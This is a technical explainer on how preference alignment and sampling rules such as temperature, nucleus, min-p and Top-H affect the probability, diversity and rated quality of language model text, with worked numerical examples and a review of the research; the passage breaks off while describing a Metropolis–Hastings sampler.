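# Probability, Quality and Sampling in Aligned Language Models

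## Language models, alignment and sampling: the terms needed

A language model is a probability distribution over texts, which means that it assigns a probability to every possible text and the probabilities add up to one. Developers of chat assistants train such a model further on people's judgements of which answers are better. Researchers call this step alignment, a word that has wider meanings in AI safety but here means only training on preferences. When the finished assistant writes, a program draws its words at random according to the model's probabilities, usually after adjusting them by a simple rule. Alignment and the adjusting rule both change which texts come out, and a small body of research covers how they affect the quality of the texts and what is lost when quality improves.

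### How a model gives a text a probability

Software first splits a text into tokens: words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model produces a probability for each token that could come next, and also for the event that the text stops there. That event counts as a token of its own, the end-of-string token. By the chain rule of probability, a text y with the tokens y₁ to yₙ has a probability equal to the product of all these conditional probabilities:

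p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁) × p(end | y)

The bar means "given". If there is a prompt, every factor is conditional on the prompt as well, though formulas usually leave it out.

Suppose each word in the text "Dogs bark loudly" is one token. A model assigns probability 1/16 to "Dogs" as the first token, 1/4 to "bark" after "Dogs", 1/8 to "loudly" after "Dogs bark", and 1/2 to the text ending there. The probability of the whole text is then 1/16 × 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/1024.

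Many papers drop the last factor to save space. In *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2023) call this an error, and they use a coin to show why the end of a text needs care. The first toss is fair. After heads, the coin always lands heads and the sequence never ends. After tails, it either lands tails again or the sequence ends, with equal probability. The finite sequences have a total probability of 1/2, and the endless run of heads has the other 1/2. So although the probabilities at each step are valid, they don't define a probability distribution over finite texts.

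The probabilities of real texts are extremely small, so people work with the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. In base 2, the example gives −4 − 2 − 3 − 1 = −10. Each factor is at most one, so each term of the sum is at most zero, and longer texts usually have lower total log-probability. If the same model gives the end of the text a probability of 1/2 after "Dogs bark", that shorter text has a log-probability of −4 − 2 − 1 = −7.

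A longer text can be more probable than a shorter one. If the model stops after "Dogs" with a probability of only 1/1024, for example, the one-word text has a log-probability of −4 − 10 = −14, lower than both longer texts. The prefix probability, however, can never rise as a text grows. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) defines it as the probability that a text sampled from the model extends a given string. In the example, it falls from 1/16 to 1/64 to 1/512.

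A comparison of total log-probabilities can thus turn into a comparison of lengths. The common remedy is to divide by the number of tokens, which can reverse the order. For example, "Dogs bark loudly" has −3.33 per token and "Dogs bark" has −3.5. Length matters for alignment research because preference training tends to make answers longer, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports. Some of the drop in total log-probability after alignment could therefore be due only to longer answers.

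A program generates text by applying the chain rule one token at a time: it draws a token, appends it to the text, gets the next set of probabilities from the model, and repeats until it draws the token that marks the end. Programs often alter the probabilities before each draw. The rules for doing so are commonly called sampling adapters (or adaptors), a name introduced in *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023). Two common ones are nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, and temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities.

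### Information content, entropy and KL divergence

The information content of a text is its negative log-probability, −log p(y), so less predictable texts carry more information. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and "Dogs bark loudly" carries 10 bits under the model above.

Entropy is the average information content of a model's own samples:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

where the sum runs over all texts. A model that gives four answers to a question with equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits. If it gives one of them 97% of the time and the other three 1% each, its entropy is about 0.24 bits. For a real model nobody can add up the sum, because there are infinitely many texts. Researchers estimate it from samples instead; Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, drew 100 samples for each prompt.

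The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution q lies from another, p:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

The KL divergence KL(q ‖ p) is a text's log-probability under q minus its log-probability under p, averaged over texts drawn from q. Let p be the model with four equally likely answers and q the one that nearly always gives the same answer. Then KL(q ‖ p) is about 1.76 bits, but KL(p ‖ q) is about 2.99 bits, so the order matters. Three of the four terms in KL(q ‖ p) are negative because q gives those answers less probability than p does, but their sum with the fourth is never negative. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that the usual estimate, an average over a limited number of samples, can still be negative.

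Entropy and KL divergence fit together in an identity that matters a good deal for this subject:

average of −log p(y) over texts drawn from q = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The left side is the information content under p of texts drawn from q. It is the sum of how varied q's texts are and how far q has moved from p. In the four-answer example, these are 0.24 and 1.76 bits, for a total of 2 bits.

### Alignment in outline

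*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, as the dominant way to align language models to human preferences. RLHF has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score, called the reward. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers with high reward.

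The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 at σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and if r₁ is higher by 1, it is about 73%. Only the difference matters, so a single reward has no meaning on its own, and adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged.

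Call the model before preference training the prior model, p, and the model after it the aligned model, q+. (The prior is usually the product of the first stage rather than the raw pretrained model.) The last stage of RLHF looks for the q+ that maximises

average reward of q+'s answers − β × KL(q+ ‖ p)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. A larger β keeps the aligned model closer to the prior and reduces the influence of the reward. In practice, the training program subtracts β × (log q+(y) − log p(y)) from the reward of each sampled answer, where log is the natural logarithm. With β at 0.1, an answer that is a thousand times more probable than under the prior loses about 0.69 points of reward. This penalty is fairly mild, since it is roughly the difference in reward between two answers when raters prefer one to the other by two to one.

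Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for texts like those it learned from, and without the penalty the language model could end up producing only a few high-reward answers. So the people who designed these methods already expected a loss of variety, and the penalty is there partly to limit it. Most RLHF implementations still include the penalty, according to Lambert's 2026 edition.

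Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, and for a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l it minimises

−log σ( β log [q+(w)/p(w)] − β log [q+(l)/p(l)] )

The quantity β log [q+(y)/p(y)] takes the place of the reward. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the prior. The loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less probable, provided that the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

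In addition to preference training, developers of leading models now use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The reward on these tasks comes from checking the answer rather than from a model of human preference.

### Which probability, and which quality?

After alignment, "the probability of a text" can mean at least three things, and mixing them up causes much confusion. For example, a polite refusal may be the most probable answer to some prompt under the aligned model, rather improbable under the prior, and very rare in human writing on the same subject. On average, texts sampled from the aligned model have at least as high a log-probability under that model as under the prior, whatever the alignment training did, because KL(q+ ‖ p) is never negative.

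Unlike the other distributions, the distribution of human text can't be computed. *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (2025) treats it as a hypothetical "human language model" and uses neural models as a proxy. The proxy is reasonable because pretraining pushes a model to give human text high probability, but it is harder to tell how close the model comes to the human distribution. By the identity above, a model's average information content on human text equals the entropy of human text plus the KL divergence from human text to the model. The lowest average that any model reaches is therefore an upper bound on the entropy of the text. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses this method to estimate the entropy of its own collection of texts at about 0.71 bits per byte. The true value could be lower, and the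 method can't show by how much.

Quality also has more than one meaning. The most direct way to measure it is to ask people. In a 2022 study, Meister and colleagues had five annotators judge each text, with 200 texts per generation method in each task. The annotators rated stories for fluency and naturalness, and summaries for quality and accuracy. Human ratings can therefore measure several different properties, and a summary can be fluent but wrong.

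Reward scores are easier to collect than human judgements because a reward model can score millions of texts. But a reward model only imitates human judgement, and a language model trained heavily to raise its scores can produce texts that score well but read badly. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* that their result strictly concerns reward. They call it quality because researchers often use reward as a proxy for quality.

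MAUVE is an automatic measure that compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human texts and gives a high score when the two are distributed alike. It does not rate individual texts. A model that always gave the same excellent answer would please raters who each saw one answer, but it would score badly on MAUVE because human texts vary.

### Likelihood, diversity and the level of comparison

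Diversity and probability under the prior are different properties, and a model's outputs can lose diversity while their average log-probability stays the same. Suppose the prior spreads its probability evenly over 1,024 answers, so that each carries 10 bits, and the aligned model always gives the same one of them. The average log-probability under the prior is unchanged, but the outputs no longer vary. Now suppose the prior gives one bland answer half the time and spreads the other half evenly over 1,024 better ones, and alignment removes the bland answer. The average information content under the prior rises from 6 bits to 11 and the entropy rises from 6 bits to 10, so the texts become both less probable and more varied. Average log-probability under the prior therefore isn't enough to determine how diversity changed, and a claim about diversity requires measuring the differences between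 outputs for the same prompt.

The last distinction is between single texts and collections. At the string level, one asks whether more probable texts have higher reward than less probable ones. At the corpus level, one averages log-probability and reward over each of several large sets of texts and compares the averages. The answers may differ in sign. Here is a made-up case with two sampling settings and two texts from each:

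| Setting | Log-probabilities | Rewards | Average log-probability | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10, −50 | 6, 2 | −30 | 4 |
| B | −20, −60 | 7, 3 | −40 | 5 |

The two more probable of the four texts have much higher rewards than the other two, but the setting with the lower average log-probability has the higher average reward. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The string-level relation is the relevant one for picking the best of several answers from one setting, and the corpus-level relation is the relevant one for choosing between settings.

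The question is whether text that people or reward models judge to be better has lower log-probability under the prior model or is less diverse, and whether a user can control the size of this effect by changing the sampling settings. Tan and colleagues claim that in large corpora generated by an aligned model, average log-probability under the prior trades off against average reward, and that the choice of sampling adaptor determines the balance between them. This is surprising because researchers in language generation have long expected a model of human text to give good text high probability.

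## Is more probable text better? Human ratings of models before alignment

Training raises the probability that a language model assigns to human writing. This seems to imply that text with high probability under the model resembles human writing and is therefore good. Tan and colleagues find this assumption in work from 2012 onwards. Researchers relied on it when they searched for a model's most probable translation or summary, and when they used perplexity to judge generated text. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits of information per token, so 3 bits per token give a perplexity of 2³ = 8. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

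A coin that lands heads 60% of the time, an example from Meister and colleagues, shows a weakness in the argument. In 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is all heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ of these mixed sequences, so one of them comes up in roughly 8% of trials, while 100 heads practically never happens. The most probable outcome can look quite unlike the usual ones, even under a perfect model of the coin.

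### The most probable text

A translation model has too many possible outputs to list, so programs normally use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at each step and can miss the most probable complete one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, devised a search that always finds it. They used the log-probability of the beam search result as a threshold, explored other translations token by token, and dropped each one when its log-probability fell below that threshold. Adding a token can't raise a translation's log-probability, so none of the dropped translations could have become the most probable one.

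For 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, the German translation that a model rated most probable was the empty string. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a human translation. A beam search that kept ten partial translations at each step scored 30.3. It missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and its output was usable largely because of these misses. With a larger model, the empty string was still the most probable translation for 25.8% of the sentences.

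This can happen even in a model that would almost never sample an empty translation. Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens, including the end-of-string token, and the model gives each a probability of 0.6. The whole translation then has a probability of about 1 in 27,000. If the model gives ending immediately a probability of 1 in 10,000, the empty string is more probable than that translation. Good translations may still have nearly all the probability in total, but it is split among so many that each has very little.

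Length accounts for much of the trouble in translation. When Stahlberg and Byrne restricted the search to outputs as long as the human translation, exact search scored 37.9, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search on the same subset of sentences. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) similarly found that the most probable translations of a given length were nearly always fluent and relevant to the source sentence. But the LLaMA models in that study also failed in several ways that fixing the length would not have corrected.

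In open-ended writing, the most probable texts tend to repeat themselves. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with about 0.8 billion parameters, continued the openings of web pages. The researchers generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method and counted how many ended in a loop, meaning the same phrase at least three times in a row. In the table, greedy search takes the most probable token at every step, and plain sampling draws each token from the model's unchanged probabilities.

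| Text | Perplexity | Bits per token | Ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 3.63 | 0.28% |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 0.58 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 0.57 | 28.94% |
| Nucleus sampling, π = 0.95 | 13.13 | 3.71 | 0.36% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 4.51 | 0.22% |

Loops persist because each repetition of a phrase raises the probability that the model gives to the next one. Beam search loops less often than greedy search, partly because its passages are shorter. Human text is much less predictable to the model than the output of either search, but more predictable than the model's own random samples, which Holtzman and colleagues describe as often incoherent.

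"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" conjectures that human text avoids the most probable words because people try not to state the obvious. If so, training a larger model in the same way wouldn't make its most probable text resemble human text. The paper doesn't test this conjecture, and part of the difference may be due to chance alone. If a coin is biased toward heads, the most probable sequence of tosses is all heads, but a long sequence will almost always include some tails.

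### Ratings across the range of probabilities

These failures concern only the extreme. To see what happens in between, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, asked 146 crowdworkers (the appendix gives 136) to rate 100 GPT-2 Large continuations with widely different log-probabilities on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Average ratings rose with log-probability up to −58.09, then fell. They call this the likelihood trap. Their examples from the high end, at −14 and −23, repeat the prompt nearly word for word, and one from the low end, at −229, is gibberish.

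The turning point is at a higher probability than the name suggests. Zhang and colleagues used 30-token continuations, so a log probability of −58.09 is about 2.8 bits per token if the logarithm is natural. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, human web text had 3.63 bits per token under the same model, and plain samples had 4.51. Zhang and colleagues also report that less than 0.5% of the model's probability lay beyond the turning point, although the share may have been close to half for some prompts. The old assumption that more probable text is better therefore held for most text that GPT-2 produces by plain sampling.

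The exact number is unreliable because each point on the curve averages only five texts. Raters also disagreed a good deal. In a follow-up, their agreement on which of two texts was better was 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Texts with the same log-probability can also differ in quality. Zhang and colleagues paired texts with equal log-probability, one from plain sampling and one from a sampling adaptor. Raters clearly preferred the texts sampled at a temperature of 0.7, but the results for other adaptors were less clear. Readers will notice the difference between a text made of moderately probable tokens and one made of very predictable tokens plus a single absurd one, even when both have the same log-probability.

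Zhang and colleagues also tried a method that favours texts that are probable as a whole. It draws each text with a probability proportional to p(y)^(1/τ), with τ below 1, and discards any text beyond the turning point. Raters liked its output less than that of temperature sampling, nucleus sampling or top-k sampling, which draws each token from the k most probable. One possible reason is that the cutoff was fixed, and it suited some prompts much better than others.

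The relation between probability and quality also depends on the task. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) compared five tasks and found that more probable texts were better in translation and summarisation but worse over much of the range in story writing. The translation result rests on automatic scores. For summaries, annotators used an eight-point scale and gave those from beam search an average of 5.2 and those from plain sampling 1.8. They even preferred the beam search summaries to the human-written ones. With stories, the best text from greedy or beam search nearly always ranked below the worst text from any sampling method. The tasks probably differ because a summary or translation has to match its source, which leaves fewer good texts to share the probability and makes the most probable text more likely to be good.

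### The expected information hypothesis

All three of these researchers also worked on the 2022 study by Meister and colleagues, which used nearly the same set-up and tried to explain why quality peaks where it does. Its starting point is communication: a text with very little information is boring, and one with too much is hard to process. Human-like text should therefore carry about as much information as human language carries on average:

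H − ε ≤ I(y) ≤ H + ε

Here I(y) is the information content of the text y, H is the entropy of human text, and ε is a small margin. This is the expected information hypothesis, which also underlies the sampling adaptor locally typical sampling.

To test it, Meister and colleagues used GPT-2 medium, fine-tuned on the story collection WritingPrompts, and the summarisation model BART, fine-tuned on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They generated texts in eight ways:

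- greedy search
- beam search with 5 and with 10 partial texts
- diverse beam search, which penalises partial texts for being alike
- plain sampling
- top-k sampling with k = 30
- nucleus sampling with π = 0.85
- minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate most similar on average to 32 random samples

For each input, the annotators scored nine texts from 0 to 7, one of which was written by a human. They gave the human text the highest score in 47% of cases and tied it for highest in another 16%. A random choice among the nine would pick the human text about 11% of the time.

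Meister and colleagues used the model's estimated entropy as a stand-in for the entropy of human text. The information content of the human texts and the best-rated generated texts clustered around this value, while the worst-rated texts tended to contain much less information. Dividing information content by text length did not change the pattern.

The formal test used four good texts for each input: the human-written one and the three that annotators ranked highest. The information content of these texts lay within one standard deviation of the entropy more often than that of plain samples, and the difference was significant at the 1% level. Across all methods, texts inside this interval also had higher average ratings than texts outside it (p < 0.001).

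### How strong the evidence is

Good texts lie near the entropy more often than chance would predict, but many bad texts do too. If information content is roughly normally distributed, about 68% of plain samples fall within one standard deviation of the entropy, whatever their quality. Yet plain samples came last in every task except story writing in the ratings that Wiher and colleagues collected, so being near the entropy can't be enough to make a text good. Meister and colleagues accept this, and treat being human-like as necessary but not sufficient for quality.

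It is harder to tell whether a text's information content must be near the entropy for the text to be good. Annotators liked beam search summaries best, and beam search looks for texts with as little information as possible. This fits the hypothesis only if the summarisation model's distribution is so concentrated that its most probable summaries carry only slightly less information than its average ones.

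The evidence also mostly compares texts inside the interval with texts that are too probable. Less than 5% of the rated texts carried more information than the interval allows, because every method except plain sampling favours probable tokens to some extent. For stories, half of the eight methods were forms of greedy or beam search, and Wiher and colleagues found that 88% to 98% of the GPT-2 medium stories from these methods ended in loops. Annotators may simply have disliked the loops. A better test would compare texts without loops at several levels of information, including levels well above the entropy.

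Another problem is that the model's entropy can differ from that of human text. For GPT-2 medium on WritingPrompts, Wiher and colleagues report a perplexity of 32.98 for plain samples and 19.28 for human stories, or about 5.0 and 4.3 bits per token. The entropy of the human stories is therefore at most about 4.3 bits per token. An interval of one standard deviation may be wide enough to hide such a gap. The turning point that Zhang and colleagues found also lay well below their model's entropy. Tan and colleagues cite the 2022 study as showing that the turning point in quality lies near the entropy of human text, but its tests do not establish this.

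The mathematical result behind the coin example doesn't carry over to single texts. In a long run of independent tosses, nearly all the probability belongs to the typical set, the sequences whose information content per toss is close to the entropy of one toss. The result also holds for some processes whose steps depend on each other, provided that the average information per step converges. Meister and colleagues point out that this isn't guaranteed for language models, because each token can depend on everything before it and a text ends permanently at the end-of-string token. The typical set is therefore only an analogy for a single text. It does apply to a large collection of independently sampled texts, where each text corresponds to one toss.

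### Newer models

GPT-2 and BART are small and old, and no study seems to have repeated these tests with human raters and an unaligned model from 2025 or 2026. The results may not hold for chat assistants either, since Tan and colleagues report that the correlation reverses in aligned models.

The closest recent work on stories, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), uses language models as judges. The unaligned versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, chose the better of two stories. With length held constant, OLMo-2 favoured the more predictable story by about 2 percentage points for an average pair, and Zephyr showed no clear preference. Both models could reliably tell a story from the same words in random order, so their choices weren't arbitrary. Still, they are a weak substitute for readers, and the paper cites evidence that model judges agree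 poorly with professional writers.

*Calibrated Surprise* (2026) suggests that quality depends on how well the words fit their context. It compares 20 literary passages with degraded versions of them, measuring how much the context reduces the text's information content. The reduction was larger for the original in every pair, whereas information content without the context sometimes rose when the text got worse. This is weak evidence because telling good writing from a damaged copy is much easier than ranking ordinary texts.

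On reasoning problems, recent results support the old assumption that more probable text is better. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sampled from an unaligned model with probabilities proportional to p(y)^α, where α is above 1. Zhang and colleagues tried the same distribution with GPT-2, with α = 1/τ and no cutoff. Accuracy on single answers in Karan and Du's experiments matched, and sometimes exceeded, that of a leading reinforcement learning method. According to *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026), this is because continuations of a prompt with higher probability under the unaligned model tend to be correct more often. Correctness differs from a human rating, but the result fits the pattern that Wiher and colleagues found across tasks, since a mathematics problem also has few acceptable answers.

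*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that power sampling helps only when the model already suits the task reasonably well, and that drawing several ordinary answers and picking the best often works as well or better. With an instruction-tuned Qwen model, an α of 1.5 raised the chance that at least one of many sampled answers was correct, while higher values lowered it. Repeated samples can also agree on the same wrong answer. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) links this risk to measuring only whether a correct answer remains reachable and ignoring how the probability is spread over the other answers.

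## How sampling adaptors change the output distribution

Text generation programs usually use a sampling adaptor rather than search or plain sampling. Meister and colleagues (2023) define an adaptor as a function that takes the model's probability distribution over the next token and returns another distribution over the same tokens. The program applies this function at every step without changing the model.

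Tan and colleagues build most adaptors from three operations. Scaling changes each probability by a formula, truncation sets the probability of some tokens to zero, and renormalisation divides what is left by its sum so that the total is one again:

new probability of y = κ(p(y)) / Σ κ(p(v)) if y is in the kept set C, and 0 otherwise

Here p(y) is the probability of token y given the text so far, κ is the scaling function, and the sum runs over the tokens v in C. Scaling changes the odds between tokens without making any of them impossible, while truncation removes some tokens and keeps the odds between the rest the same.

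If truncation keeps a total probability of m, each kept token becomes 1/m times as probable, and the KL divergence KL(new ‖ old) is −log m. This divergence depends only on how much probability truncation removes, not on which tokens held it. The reverse divergence, KL(old ‖ new), is infinite because the new distribution gives zero probability to tokens that the old one allows.

### Seven rules applied to one distribution

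Suppose a model gives the possible next tokens A to G the probabilities 0.42, 0.25, 0.15, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The entropy of this distribution is about 1.53 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/τ and renormalises. At τ = 0.5 this means squaring each probability. A's probability of 0.42 squared is 0.1764, and dividing by the sum of the seven squares, 0.2716, gives a new probability of about 0.65. G falls from 0.02 to about 0.0015. At τ = 2 this means taking square roots, which lowers A to 0.28 and raises G to 0.06.

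Greedy search and temperature sampling look like rules of thumb, but *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) derives both as exact solutions of one optimisation problem. For temperature, the solution is the distribution q that maximises

average of log p(y) over tokens drawn from q + τ × H(q)

When τ is zero, only the first term remains, so q puts all the probability on the most probable token, which is greedy search. The formula resembles the objective of the last stage of RLHF, with log-probability in place of the reward and an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty.

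Top-k sampling with k = 3 keeps A, B and C, which together have a probability of 0.82. Nucleus sampling with a threshold π of 0.85 also keeps D, because 0.82 is just below the threshold. The number of tokens that nucleus sampling keeps varies with the shape of the distribution. If A had a probability of 0.95, nucleus sampling would keep only A, while top-k sampling with k = 3 would also keep two unlikely tokens.

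Locally typical sampling keeps the tokens whose information content is closest to the entropy of the distribution, adding them in order of closeness until their total probability reaches π. The information content of A, B, C and D is 0.87, 1.39, 1.90 and 2.53 nats. B is closest to the entropy of 1.53 nats, followed by C and then A. With π = 0.35, the rule keeps only B and C and drops A, the most probable token. Nucleus sampling with the same π keeps only A. The two rules differ less at larger thresholds, and with π = 0.85 both keep A to D.

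In η-sampling, the program keeps every token whose probability is above a threshold η:

η = min(ε, √ε × e^(−H))

where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution and ε is a small number that the user chooses. With ε = 0.0002, the threshold here is 0.0002, and all seven tokens survive. The second term matters only when H exceeds about 4.26 nats, which is the entropy of an even choice among 71 tokens. It protects against very flat distributions. If 10,000 tokens each had a probability of 0.0001, a fixed threshold of 0.0002 would remove every one of them, but the second term lowers the threshold to about 0.0000014 and they all survive.

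Min-p, from *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), also uses a threshold, but sets it to a fixed fraction of the top token's probability. It keeps every token at or above the threshold. The paper recommends a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.1, the threshold is 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042, so min-p keeps A to E. At 0.05, the threshold is 0.021, so min-p also keeps F.

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2025) object in *Top-H Decoding* that the top token's probability is a poor measure of how certain the model is. Two distributions can share the same top probability while one spreads the rest over a few good candidates and the other over a long tail, and min-p applies the same threshold to both. Top-H instead limits the entropy of the new distribution q to a fraction α of the entropy of the original distribution p, H(q) ≤ α × H(p). Among the sets of tokens that satisfy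 this limit, the ideal one has the distribution closest to the original by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. They prove that this is the set with the largest total probability and that finding it is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

Top-H therefore uses a shortcut. It adds tokens in order of decreasing probability and stops before the one that would push the entropy over the limit. With the default α of 0.4, the limit in the example is 0.61 nats. A alone has an entropy of zero, while A and B together have 0.66 nats, so Top-H keeps only A. The shortcut misses the best answer here, because A and C together have an entropy of 0.58 nats, which is within the limit, and a total probability of 0.57, compared with 0.42 for A alone.

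| Rule | Setting | Tokens kept | Probability kept | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | τ = 0.5 | A–G | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Temperature | τ = 2 | A–G | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Top-k | k = 3 | A–C | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Nucleus | π = 0.85 | A–D | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Nucleus | π = 0.35 | A | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Locally typical | π = 0.35 | B, C | 0.40 | 0 |
| η-sampling | ε = 0.0002 | A–G | 1.00 | 0.42 |
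| Min-p | 0.1 | A–E | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Top-H | α = 0.4 | A | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Users often combine temperature with truncation, and the order matters. Implementations of min-p apply the temperature first. Setting τ = 2 takes the square root of the ratio of each token's probability to A's, so a min-p fraction of 0.1 removes only tokens that were less than 0.01 times as probable as A before the temperature was applied. All seven tokens remain instead of five.

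Nguyen and colleagues give an example with a sentence about rainbows that breaks off before the word "light". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. At temperature τ = 3 this falls to 34.4%, and thousands of unsuitable words share most of the rest. Nucleus sampling with π = 0.9 must then include many of these words to reach a total of 90%, which leaves "light" with 38.2%. Min-p keeps only two words, "light" with 80.9% and "sunlight" with 19.1%. Both rules would have kept only "light" if truncation had come before the temperature, so the difference between them here comes largely from how they truncate a distribution that a high temperature has already flattened.

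### Normalising at every step or once

The rules above renormalise at every step, which is called local normalisation. This has a side effect on the probabilities of whole texts, and Tan and colleagues illustrate it with a small model. The first token is *a* or *b*, with a probability of 0.5 each. After *a*, the next token is *a* with probability 0.4, *b* with 0.1, *c* with 0.1, or the end of the text with 0.4. After *b*, the probabilities are 0.1 for *a*, 0.4 for *b*, 0.2 for *c* and 0.3 for the end. Two of the possible texts have the probabilities

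p(*aaa*) = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.032

p(*bbb*) = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.024

Now apply top-k sampling with k = 2. After *a*, the kept options are *a* and the end, with 0.4 each, and renormalisation raises both to 0.5. After *b*, they are *b* and the end, with 0.4 and 0.3, which become 4/7 and 3/7. The new probabilities are

*aaa*: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

*bbb*: 0.5 × 4/7 × 4/7 × 3/7 ≈ 0.070

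The order has reversed, although truncation removed no token from either text. The kept tokens have a total probability of 0.8 after *a* and only 0.7 after *b*. Each text has three such steps, so local normalisation divides the probability of *aaa* by 0.8³ and that of *bbb* by 0.7³. In general, it raises the relative probability of texts with steps where truncation removed a lot of probability, which are often steps where the model's next-token distribution was spread out.

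Global normalisation avoids the reversal. It multiplies the scaled and truncated probabilities along the text without dividing at each step, then divides the product by Z, the sum of these products over all finite texts. For pure truncation, the result is the original distribution restricted to texts whose tokens all survive. In the example, the surviving texts consist only of *a*s or only of *b*s. The original probabilities of the *a* texts add up to 1/3 and those of the *b* texts to 1/4, so Z is 7/12. The new probabilities are about 0.055 for *aaa* and 0.041 for *bbb*, in the same ratio of 4 to 3 as before truncation.

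Global normalisation also changes the probability of the first token. Under local normalisation, *a* and *b* each remain at 0.5, since top-2 sampling keeps both. Under global normalisation, *a* has a probability of 4/7, because top-2 sampling removes less of the probability that follows *a* than of the probability that follows *b*. The next-token distribution alone isn't enough to calculate this, which is why almost everyone uses local normalisation.

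*Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) proves that for at least one language model, the KL divergence between the two versions grows in proportion to the maximum length of the text. It also gives an upper bound on the divergence, which depends on the smallest amount of probability that truncation keeps in any context. Nucleus sampling always keeps at least π of the probability, so each step divides a text's probability by a number between π and 1. Top-k sampling has no such guarantee. For example, if 1,000 tokens are equally likely, k = 3 keeps 0.3% of the probability.

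### Texts that never end

Truncation can also remove the end-of-string token. Suppose a model has the seven-token distribution at every step, and G is the end-of-string token. Plain sampling ends a text after 49 other tokens on average. Top-k sampling with k = 3 always removes G, so it puts all of the probability on endless strings. In practice, a length limit cuts the text off, which hides the problem.

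Real models are less extreme because the end-of-text token becomes probable in some contexts, and the text can end as long as the rule keeps the token there. A program could still get into a loop in which the rule always removes the token. Temperature sampling can't cause this in the example because it never lowers the probability of G to zero.

Global normalisation gives infinite strings no probability, because the normalising constant Z is a sum over finite texts only. It requires Z to be positive and finite. If a rule removes the end-of-string token in every context, no finite text can be generated, so Z is zero and the globally normalised distribution doesn't exist.

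At temperatures above 1, Z can be infinite. In the same seven-token model at τ = 2, the weight of a text is the product of the square roots of its token probabilities. The square roots for A to F add up to about 2.2, so the texts with n tokens before the end have a total weight of about 0.14 × 2.2ⁿ, which grows without limit. Tan and colleagues state in an appendix that such sums are finite whenever the end-of-string probability stays above some fixed positive number, as it does here. But their proof applies a bound on the probability of a single text of length n to the sum over all texts of that length. Local normalisation at τ = 2 still works for this model, and makes its texts shorter.

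### The Metropolis–Hastings sampler

Nobody can compute Z for a real model. Tan and colleagues get around this with the independent Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios of probabilities, so that Z cancels. It uses the locally normalised adaptor to propose texts and then corrects how often each one appears:

1. Draw a text y with the locally normalised adaptor and make it the current text.
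2. Draw another text y′ in the same way, independently of y.
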